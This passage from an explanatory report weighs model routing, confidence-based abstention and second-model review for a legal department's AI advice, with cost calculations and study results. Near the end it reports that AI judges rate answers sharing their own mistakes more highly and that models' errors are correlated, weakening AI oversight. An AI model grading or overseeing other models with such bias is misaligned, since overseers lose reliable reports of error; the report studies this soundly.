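Their explanation is that routers mainly learn which models are strong overall. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 85%, a router that captures little about each question will predict a higher score for the first model nearly every time. Routers with this limitation therefore all behave much like the single best model. Using about ten times as many training questions, larger encoders and further training did not solve the problem, and improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing routers the beginning of each model's answer, which would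 move routing closer to judging the advice.

### Why ties make routing hard to learn

Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues ask whether a router can learn anything from a given benchmark. Their November 2026 audit covers 66 models and four benchmarks: Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and IFEval (following instructions). They trained the ridge-regression router on part of each benchmark, tested it on another part, and repeated this with 30 different splits.

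| Benchmark | Single best model's score | Headroom | Share of models tied for best (median question) | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.722 | 0.200 | 36% | 8.1% |
| GPQA | 0.803 | 0.193 | 55% | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.903 | 0.091 | 76% | −14.7% |
| IFEval | 0.951 | below 0.05 | 88% | −32.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the oracle scored 0.922 and the router gained about 1.6 of the 20 available points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the other three benchmarks, the router scored 1.3 to 2.4 points below the single best model. The −32.4% for IFEval looks large only because so few points were available on that benchmark.

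GPQA and Omni-MATH have almost the same headroom, so headroom alone does not explain why the router lost on one and gained on the other. One difference is the number of ties. On a typical GPQA question, 36 of the 66 models are right. To train a router to name the best model, someone must label one of those 36 the "winner", more or less at random. Such labels are mostly noise, and even a router that always chose a correct model would match them only once in 36 times.

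Predicting a score for every model, as the ridge router does, avoids arbitrary winners. But a question that most models get right provides very little evidence about which of them is better. Only 1.1% of GPQA questions had a unique best model, compared with 8.4% of Omni-MATH questions.

Coarse scoring causes many of these ties. GPQA answers are either right or wrong, while Omni-MATH answers can receive five different scores, so a partly correct solution counts for more than a completely wrong one. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues also tried grouping similar questions and choosing from the models that did best on each group. On Omni-MATH, this scored 1.6 points higher than choosing from the models that did best overall. When they rescored every answer as either fully correct or wrong, the advantage disappeared. They do not claim to have shown that ties and coarse scores are the cause, because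 the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The legal department has the same shortage of information. Detecting a two-point difference between two systems takes about 1,170 questions, and a router has to detect such differences separately for each kind of question. Grading answers by how serious an error would be, instead of as right or wrong, would provide more information per answer.

### The case for routing

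Supporters of routing can reply that it is also meant to save money. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best routers matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, or exceeded its accuracy by up to 4%. Agrawal and Gupta report larger savings with older models. Their router scored 0.843, compared with 0.812 for GPT-4, at about a third of the cost. A cheaper setting scored 0.794 at about a twelfth of GPT-4's cost.

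Routing can also help more when the questions come from clearly different fields. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 recent models 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best model missed 29 questions that some other model answered correctly. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29, and giving each language its own entries recovered two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router to recover.

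With the table that Lee adopted, models answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, while the single best model answered 245 for $7.69. At those prices, using the table would save the legal department about $15 in fees over 1,000 questions. The extra accuracy, 5.8 percentage points, would be worth about $2.9 million if the department acted on every answer unchecked and the gain carried over to its own work. The gain might not carry over, because Lee built the table and tested it on the same 294 questions. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so Lee may have matched models to datasets as much as to tasks.

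Shihab and colleagues found that the gains can be much smaller on new questions from a single benchmark. They tested routers with eight small models on four benchmarks, using questions held out from training. The headroom was between 9.7 and 30.7 points, and the best router captured between 7.5% and 14.4% of it. After correcting for the number of routers they had compared, they could not rule out that the best one gave no improvement.

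The choice of models also matters. In *LLMRouterBench*, adding models to the pool brought smaller and smaller gains, and a few strong models could offer more than a larger random selection. Choosing models with different strengths gives the router real choices to make, but it can lower the quality of the answers. On Omni-MATH, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues compared a varied group of eight models with the eight strongest. The router captured more of the headroom within the varied group, but its answers scored eight points lower because that group contained weaker models. A high share of captured headroom is therefore a poor reason to prefer one pool to another.

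Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues found more encouraging results when they applied their audit to 12 further public tasks. The ridge router beat the single best model on nine of them, though typically by less than one point, while nearest-neighbour routing did so on only three. This is a weak case for a learned router if a buyer has only one kind of question. Lee's simple table is probably a better starting point for buyers whose questions fall into distinct fields.

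### How large providers route questions

Microsoft sells a router as part of Foundry, its service for companies that build AI applications. According to Microsoft's guide, a small trained model reads the request and any earlier conversation, estimates which model would give the best result, and sends the request to that model. The response includes the name of the model that answered. Microsoft's *model-router* page lists more than 40 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and others. Microsoft says in the guide that the router's savings were validated on benchmarks, but gives no figures there.

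Customers choose between three modes. The default, Balanced, picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best, according to Microsoft. Cost mode widens this to about 5% to 6%, and Quality mode ignores cost. If one percent of quality means one more wrong answer in 100, Balanced mode could cost the legal department $500 to $1,000 per unchecked question to save a few cents. Microsoft recommends Quality mode for critical tasks such as legal review. There is also a charge for each prompt the router reads, which reduces any savings (InfoQ, 2026).

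Microsoft adds new models to the current version of the router without changing the version number. A customer who has tested the router may therefore be using a different set of advisers a month later. Customers can prevent this by restricting the router to a list of models they choose.

ChatGPT used to determine automatically when a question needed a slower model that reasons at length. The Decoder reports that many users found this system opaque, and that OpenAI later moved the automatic option into a settings menu. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro subscribers now choose the level of thinking themselves. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add more thinking automatically. But *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that in ChatGPT Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, the software picks the model for each task and can use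 several.

The model may also change for reasons unrelated to the question. When subscribers reach a usage limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to an older model at a medium level of thinking. A lawyer who asks the week's hardest question after reaching the limit may therefore get an answer from a weaker model.

### Testing a router on one's own questions

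The department can use last year's 1,000 questions to test whether a router would help. It should split them at random into two halves and use the first to choose the best model overall, choose the best model for each field of law, and train the router if it needs training. Nobody should use the second half until those choices are final, when it can be used to measure the results. Otherwise the router will look better than it is, because it will be tested on questions it was fitted to.

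Each candidate model should answer every question twice, because some apparent differences between models are due to chance. When Lee repeated an identical test, 5.37% of the scores changed. The department then counts the questions that the single best model gets wrong both times and another model gets right both times. If there are only three among 500, a router could reliably add at most 0.6 points of accuracy. In a department that uses the $150 check, each point is worth $162 per question, so the full gain would save about $97,000 a year. A router that achieved a tenth of that gain would save less than $10,000, the price of five answers from counsel, so the department need not pursue routing further.

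As in a comparison of two systems, counsel needs to answer only the questions on which the models' answers differ. If three models give conflicting answers to 12% of the 1,000 questions, having counsel answer those 120 costs $240,000.

If there is enough headroom, the department compares three policies on the second half: the single best model, a table with one model for each field of law, and the router. Suppose the router is right on 20 questions that the single best model gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that it gets right. The router then gains 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.5 points from the formula for comparing two systems. With checks, that gain is worth about $389,000 a year. But if the table already gains 2 points, the router beats it by only two questions in 500, which could easily be luck. The table would then be the better choice, since the department's lawyers can read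 and correct it themselves.

The department should also add up what the errors under each policy would have cost, because a router can raise average accuracy and still send the one acquisition question to a model that handles it badly.

Microsoft offers a tool that shows how its router would distribute a customer's own prompts among models. The tool doesn't show whether the answers would be right, so the department still has to grade them. If the department adopts a commercial router, it should restrict the router to the models it tested, record which model answers each question, and repeat the test before adding another model.

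## Using only the answers that pass a confidence threshold

A confidence filter, unlike a router, works after the system has answered. The department has one system answer every question, uses the answers whose confidence scores pass a threshold, and sends the rest to counsel.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule applies equally well to advice. Let p be the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Acting on the answer costs pc on average, where c is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and escalating it costs R. The department should therefore use the answer only if pc is less than R, or

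p < R/c

which is $2,000/$50,000, or 4%. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the same principle more generally: a system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining.

The department only needs to know whether p is above or below 4%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. Suppose answers marked 0.99 are wrong 3% of the time and answers marked 0.95 are wrong 10% of the time. Both scores are overconfident, but the department can still put its threshold between them.

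The threshold depends on what is at stake. If an error would cost $10,000, the department can accept a 20% chance of one. If it would cost $4 million, the limit is 0.05%. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a version of the rule for questions with different error costs. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and an unnecessary refusal loses C points. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least

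(L − C)/(1 + L)

When C is 2, the confidence threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 5 points and 94% if it loses 50.

Chow's rule covers the choice between using an answer and escalating it. If the department can also buy the $150 check, it needs two thresholds, which are the break-even rates worked out earlier. It should follow answers with less than about a 1% chance of being wrong, escalate those with more than about a 10% chance, and check the ones in between.

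### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions on which the department uses the AI's answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers it uses. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Suppose that system B answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong. The department sorts the answers from most to least confident and works out what would have happened at six thresholds:

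| Answers used | Coverage | Wrong answers used | Selective risk | Error rate of the answers just added | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% | $1,500 |
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | $1,250 |
| 700 | 70% | 12 | 1.7% | 3.5% | $1,200 |
| 800 | 80% | 22 | 2.8% | 10% | $1,500 |
| 900 | 90% | 42 | 4.7% | 20% | $2,300 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 38% | $4,000 |

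The cost is lowest when the department uses 700 answers. The next 100 answers contain ten errors, so using them would save $200,000 in fees but lose $500,000. With them included, selective risk is still only 2.8%. Loosening the threshold until selective risk reached 4% would go too far, because Chow's rule applies to each answer, not to the average.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports results for three small decision-making models. On its harder test questions, withholding the least confident 20% of decisions raised accuracy to between 92.5% and 94.7%, and withholding half raised it above 99.3%. Averaged over all coverage levels, the middle-sized model's selective risk (the error rate among the decisions kept) was 13.8% in law, while none of the three models exceeded about 1.5% in medicine, so a filter that works well on medical questions may be much less effective on legal ones.

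### How a filter can reverse a ranking

System A is the more accurate adviser, with 50 errors on the same 1,000 questions. But its confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are wrong. Whatever threshold the department sets, about 5% of the answers that pass will be wrong, which is above the 4% limit. Without a check, the best policy with system A is to escalate every question, at $2,000 each.

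System B makes 80 errors, but 68 of them are among its 300 least confident answers. Escalating those 300 costs $600,000, and the 12 errors among the other 700 cost another $600,000, for an average of $1,200 per question. System B is the better choice even though it is less accurate. A system with useless confidence scores would have to err on less than 2.4% of questions to cost less.

With the $150 check on every answer, system A costs $1,160 per question, slightly less than system B with filtering. Checking all of system B's answers would cost $1,646. But the department can combine system B's confidence scores with the check by following the 300 most confident answers, checking the next 500, and escalating the last 200. This costs about $1,000 per question and lets through 8 errors, compared with 15 for system A with checks. These figures assume that the checker catches the same share of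 errors at every confidence level, but errors in answers that the system is fairly sure about may also be harder for the checker to spot.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 real models and found that some models that answered fewer questions correctly scored higher overall. The test had 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined, for example because information was missing or a premise was false. AI judges compared the questions four at a time and picked those where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and these choices determined how much an error on each question counted. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any other model, and GPT-5 answered 61%. But GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall (0.735 against 0.730, out of 1) because it declined 80% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. Gemini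 3.6 Flash got the highest score, 0.823, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly.

A test in which half the questions have no good answer favours cautious models, so the legal department should expect smaller differences. Still, better reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. When Lei and colleagues let four of the models think at length, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 points, but all four declined fewer of the questions they should have declined, and only one model's overall score improved noticeably.

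### Where confidence scores come from

A useful measure of a confidence score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information, like system A's, and 1 for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. System B's AUROC is about 0.86.

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low probabilities just for being long, so researchers often use the average per token instead. Either way, the score partly reflects wording, since a correct answer that could be phrased in ten ways may get a low probability for each phrasing.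 Buyers may also find these numbers hard to obtain for commercial models, as Lei and colleagues did.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when small models are asked for their confidence as a percentage, they give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all of them have the same score. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test described earlier had the same problem.

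The department can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course put science and mathematics questions to models from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. Agreement was only a weak sign of correctness. In 77% of cases on the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but agreed with itself less often, so its agreement was a better sign of correctness. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

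In self-verification, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is correct. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the word "true" as its verdict. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this in May 2026 on five small models with two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most, were:

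| Confidence score | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | Selective risk at 50% coverage | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.555 | 36.2% | 0.593 | 39.2% |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.753 | 14.8% | 0.742 | 25.7% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% | 0.667 | 35.1% |

On the science questions, self-verification cut selective risk to a third of what average token probability gave. On TruthfulQA it helped only a little, and whole-answer probability, which needs no second step, worked much better. Two other models became worse than guessing on TruthfulQA. The AUROC of one fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. The wording of the request also affected the results for some models.

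Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but miss a false statement that reads fluently. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. If it is true, self-verification would help least when a legal AI system has learned a common misunderstanding of the law.

Studies that compare these sources disagree about which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Published calibration scores are not a reliable guide either. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that if two models report certainty in every answer, the more accurate one gets the better calibration score, although neither model's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. When the study compared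 models at equal accuracy, the ranking often reversed. In *Chinese Decision*, the largest of the three models was the best for filtering despite its worse calibration. The department should therefore draw a risk-coverage curve for each candidate system, using the department's own questions, and compare the lowest cost on each curve.

### Training a model to hold back answers

Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared this in October 2026 with an ordinary confidence threshold. A trained model may look better just because it answers fewer questions, so the researchers set the threshold to give the same coverage as the trained model. They then separated two ways of lowering selective risk:

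selective risk = (original error rate − share withheld × D)/coverage − G

D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. G is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers used. For system B at 70% coverage, the original error rate is 8%, D is 68/300 and G is zero. The withheld wrong answers make up 6.8% of all answers, so selective risk is (8% − 6.8%)/70%, or 1.7%.

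TruthRL, a leading method of training models to abstain, had a D of 84.3%, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. A threshold on average token probability reached 59.5%, but a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL was therefore no better than the semantic entropy threshold at choosing which answers to withhold, and its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

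This led the researchers to train models only for accuracy and add the threshold afterwards. They measured confidence with a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate among those answers was 1.5 points lower on average with the threshold than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other training methods. The threshold did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

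A threshold is also easier to adjust, because a user can move it at any time. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. However, the models in this study were small and answered from memory. Even with the better method, selective risk was about 26% at TruthRL's coverage, which is far too high for the legal department.

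Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. On mathematics problems, one trained model's choices scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five complete answers. Simply teaching models the correct choices cut their average performance in mathematics to about a third of its original level, but reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices, preserved it.

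### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A department that wants the lowest average cost can choose the threshold that did best on past questions. Owners who want a limit on errors need more than this, because a rate of 12 errors in 700 answers is only an estimate of the true rate, which could be higher.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this. The department begins with a calibration set, which is a sample of questions whose correct answers it knows. The AI answers each question, and the department records the confidence score and whether the answer was right. The department also fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.

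For each threshold, the department counts the n answers that pass and the x errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk, using the same method as for audits. Trying several thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the department divides the permitted chance of failure among them. With six thresholds and a 5% chance of failure overall, each bound is

BETA.INV(1 − 0.05/6, x + 1, n − x)

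The department chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than its target. If no threshold qualifies, the system can't meet the target on the available evidence.

Suppose the 1,000 answers from system B are the calibration set and the target is 3%. The upper bounds on selective risk are 2.8% at 30% coverage, 2.7% at 50%, 3.3% at 70% and 4.5% at 80%. The department must therefore limit coverage to 50%, although the observed selective risk at 70% was only 1.7%. The guarantee adds $50 per question to the cost. With 300 calibration questions and errors in the same proportions, no threshold would meet the 3% target. Even with 1,000 questions, no threshold meets a 1% target.

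Buying 1,000 answers from counsel would cost $2 million, more than the filter would save in two years, but a department that sent all its questions to counsel last year already has the answers.

Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on seven older models by randomly splitting sets of questions 100 times. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 16.8%. With a target error rate of 5%, the procedure used 66% of the model's answers, and 4.4% of those were wrong. Vicuna-7B had an error rate of 41%, and the procedure never found a threshold that met the same target.

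### What the guarantee covers

With 95% confidence, the guarantee limits the average error rate among the answers used. It does not apply to any single answer. It also requires exchangeability, which here means that future questions must come from the same mix as the calibration questions and the system must not change.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026) shows what can happen when the mix of questions changes. Conformal methods use a calibration set to attach guarantees to a model's outputs while assuming little about the data. The researchers calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a target of 10% for selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Selective risk exceeded the target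 in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5% of trials.

The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by another model's scores, the target still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. A legal department could easily cause such a shift itself if its staff stop asking the AI routine questions once they have learnt the answers.

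Changing the instructions can make a threshold just as unreliable. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, selective risk rose to 20.3%, twice the target. Setting a new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Confidence scores may also fail to carry over to a new set of questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used 2,000 trivia questions to train a selector that judges a model's answers. On new questions from the same collection, the selector accepted 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% using the model's own calibrated confidence, and the error rate among accepted answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On a second collection of factual questions, the selector still beat the model's own confidence but scored worse than declining every question would have.

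Random mistakes in the calibration labels are less dangerous, because they mostly make the threshold stricter. In the July study, flipping 5% of the labels reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 57%, and selective risk fell too. Mistakes that the grader shares with the AI would make the threshold looser, because the department would count wrong answers as right.

#### Averages that hide a bad group

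Selective risk, like an overall error rate, can be low even when the error rate for one group of questions is high. Suppose the department uses 700 answers from system B, of which 650 are routine and 50 are about ending contracts, and each group contains 6 errors. Selective risk is 1.7% overall but 12% for the contract questions. Escalating those 50 as well would cost $100,000 and prevent $300,000 in losses.

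The July 2026 study therefore sets a separate threshold for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. It divides the permitted chance of failure among all the groups, so the guarantee covers all of them at once. If an answer fails the threshold for its narrowest group, or that group has no valid threshold, the method tries the next broader group. It calibrates each broader threshold only on the answers that reach it, because their questions tend to be harder than average.

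With the original mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the 10% target in 11% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The group method never exceeded it in 500 trials for either model. But coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder set of exam questions, the method withheld nearly all answers.

Small groups of questions are the main obstacle for a legal department. Even for a single threshold, showing that selective risk is below 4% takes 74 answers without an error, or nearly four years of questions about acquisitions. If the department instead used a threshold for all contract questions, the guarantee for an answer about an acquisition would be based mostly on other kinds of contract. The department would do better to escalate that answer.

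#### Advice with no single right answer

For all these methods, someone has to mark each calibration answer as right or wrong. That is easy for multiple-choice questions and notice periods, but much harder for a long memo. For free-form answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its wording was close enough to that of a reference answer. This may be adequate for trivia, but two legal sentences can differ by a single "not" and mean opposite things.

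The problem is worse for long memos. If a memo contains 40 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the memo has only a 67% chance of containing no errors (0.99⁴⁰). A filter on whole memos would reject nearly all of them. The department could score each claim separately and escalate only the doubtful ones, but this would not reveal an issue the memo left out, such as what the client told the supplier after a late delivery. And if two competent lawyers would disagree about whether to settle a case, the department has no correct answer to use in calibrating a threshold for that recommendation.

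## Having a second model check each answer

The answering system's own confidence score is of little use for catching wrong answers that the system scores highly. A second model may catch some of them, and running it usually costs a few cents, compared with $150 for the check in the running example. The department could use a second model for review, selection or flagging. In review, the second model reads the first model's answer and either keeps it or rewrites it. In selection, both models answer independently and a rule picks one answer. In flagging, the department sends a question to counsel whenever the models disagree.

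### Review compared with the better model alone

Researchers usually judge a second model's review by how much it improves the first model's answers. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) argue in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* that this measure makes review look better than it is, because anyone with access to two models could just use the better one. They tested 48 pairs of models, with each model reviewing the other, which gave 96 combinations of first model and reviewer. The 12 models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and programs graded the answers.

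When the stronger model reviews the weaker one,

gain over the first model = gap between the two models + gain over the stronger model

In mathematics, having Qwen3-8B review Llama-3.1-8B's answers raised accuracy by 33.2 percentage points over Llama-3.1-8B alone. Qwen3-8B working alone was 39.6 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B, so adding the review step to Llama-3.1-8B was 6.4 points less accurate than using Qwen3-8B by itself, and it cost more.

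| Result of review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the first model alone | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the first model | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the first model, worse than the stronger one | 22 | not possible |
| Better than the first model, level with the stronger one | 19 | not possible |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

Review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 combinations. On average, it scored 3.1 points below the stronger model alone when the stronger model was the reviewer, and 1.6 points below when the weaker model was. Larger gaps between the models made the result worse. Seven of the nine successes were among the 26 combinations in which a weaker model reviewed a model less than 8 points ahead of it, but review did harm in another seven of those 26.

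### Why reviewers repeat the first model's mistakes

One problem is to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied Llama's list, which ended at 29, and answered 10.

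This was typical. When the reviewer had answered a question correctly alone and the first model had got it wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model reviewing and 17% with the weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers matched the first model's. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this kind of pull towards a number or answer already seen.

Zhang and Shrestha checked whether a second pass alone could explain the losses. On a subset of the maths and knowledge questions, they showed reviewers their own earlier answers instead of the other model's. In 961 cases, the reviewer had originally been right and the other model wrong. Reviewers kept the right answer in 916 of these cases when shown their own answer, and in 524 when shown the other model's.

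Telling the reviewer to write down its own answer before considering the other one did not help. With this instruction, reviewers in four combinations kept 55% of such answers, compared with 61% under the original instructions. Once a reviewer had written down a right answer, it changed that answer on only one question in 144. The other model's answer had its effect earlier, because it was already in the text the reviewer was reading. The department should therefore ask the second model in a separate conversation that doesn't include the first model's answer.

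### Choosing between two independent answers

Zhang and Shrestha's selector has both models answer separately. A small program then estimates which answer is more likely to be right, using the probabilities the models gave their words, the lengths of the answers, and whether the answers agree. The selector was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one.

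Selection also took less computing work than review. It used 1.9 times as much as the stronger model alone, while review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much, mainly because the reviewer has to read the whole first answer. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, most of the difference between selection and review disappears.

The gain over using the stronger model alone was only 1.2 points, about 15% of the possible gain. A commercial judge model that read both answers gained 4.1 points, at a cost of at most 21 cents per 1,000 questions. Selection also depends on graded examples. A rule that didn't need them, which picked the answer with the higher average word probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

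Showing the reviewer both its own answer and the other model's, without labels, worked somewhat better than ordinary review when the reviewer was the stronger model. This was still 4 to 5 points less accurate than the selector and needed an extra call.

### Whether this holds for frontier models

Zhang and Shrestha tested models that are small by current standards, and nearly all the tests had extended reasoning switched off. The newer evidence on large models comes mostly from programming. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 recent programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both set to high reasoning effort. The reviewing model could read the program but not run it.

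| First model | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Again, no form of review beat the stronger model alone. Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 solved 104 problems and cost 44 cents per problem, while Claude alone solved 106 and cost 23 cents per problem. A difference of two problems could be luck, but it gives no reason to pay for the review.

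The cause may be different, though. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13 when it reviewed them, so it seems to have changed too much rather than copied too readily. Self-review also improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 12.9 points but barely changed that of the small models.

Zhang and Shrestha also tested Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on 500 maths problems. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it kept 93% of its own right answers on problems Llama had missed, up from 77% without extended reasoning, but it still scored 2.8 points lower than it did alone. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it gave up 21 of the 64 right answers that Qwen3-32B had missed, mostly by adopting Qwen3-32B's mistakes. Models that reason at length may therefore be less easily misled by a weaker model but still defer to a stronger one. This is tentative because the test covers only one reviewer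 and one subject.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is more favourable to checking. It found that stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other model families. But according to Zhang and Shrestha, the study measured improvement over the first model, not over the stronger model alone.

Frontier models probably still add little as reviewers when they have only the question and the answer. A reviewer that can look things up has a better chance of catching errors. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up the line that showed it was wrong. The legal department would probably gain more by giving its checker the contract and the relevant statutes than by paying for a more capable checker without them.

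### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is useful only where its errors differ from the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

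Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

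or 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the models' probabilities. The more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A department that uses a model to grade its audits may therefore greatly underestimate the error rate, and may even pick the wrong adviser.

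These models are old, but newer ones look no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Among frontier models, using different providers made almost no difference.

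If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For these three judges, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less than asking different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by the same model, compared with 0.59 between different models. As a result, 30 attempts by the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

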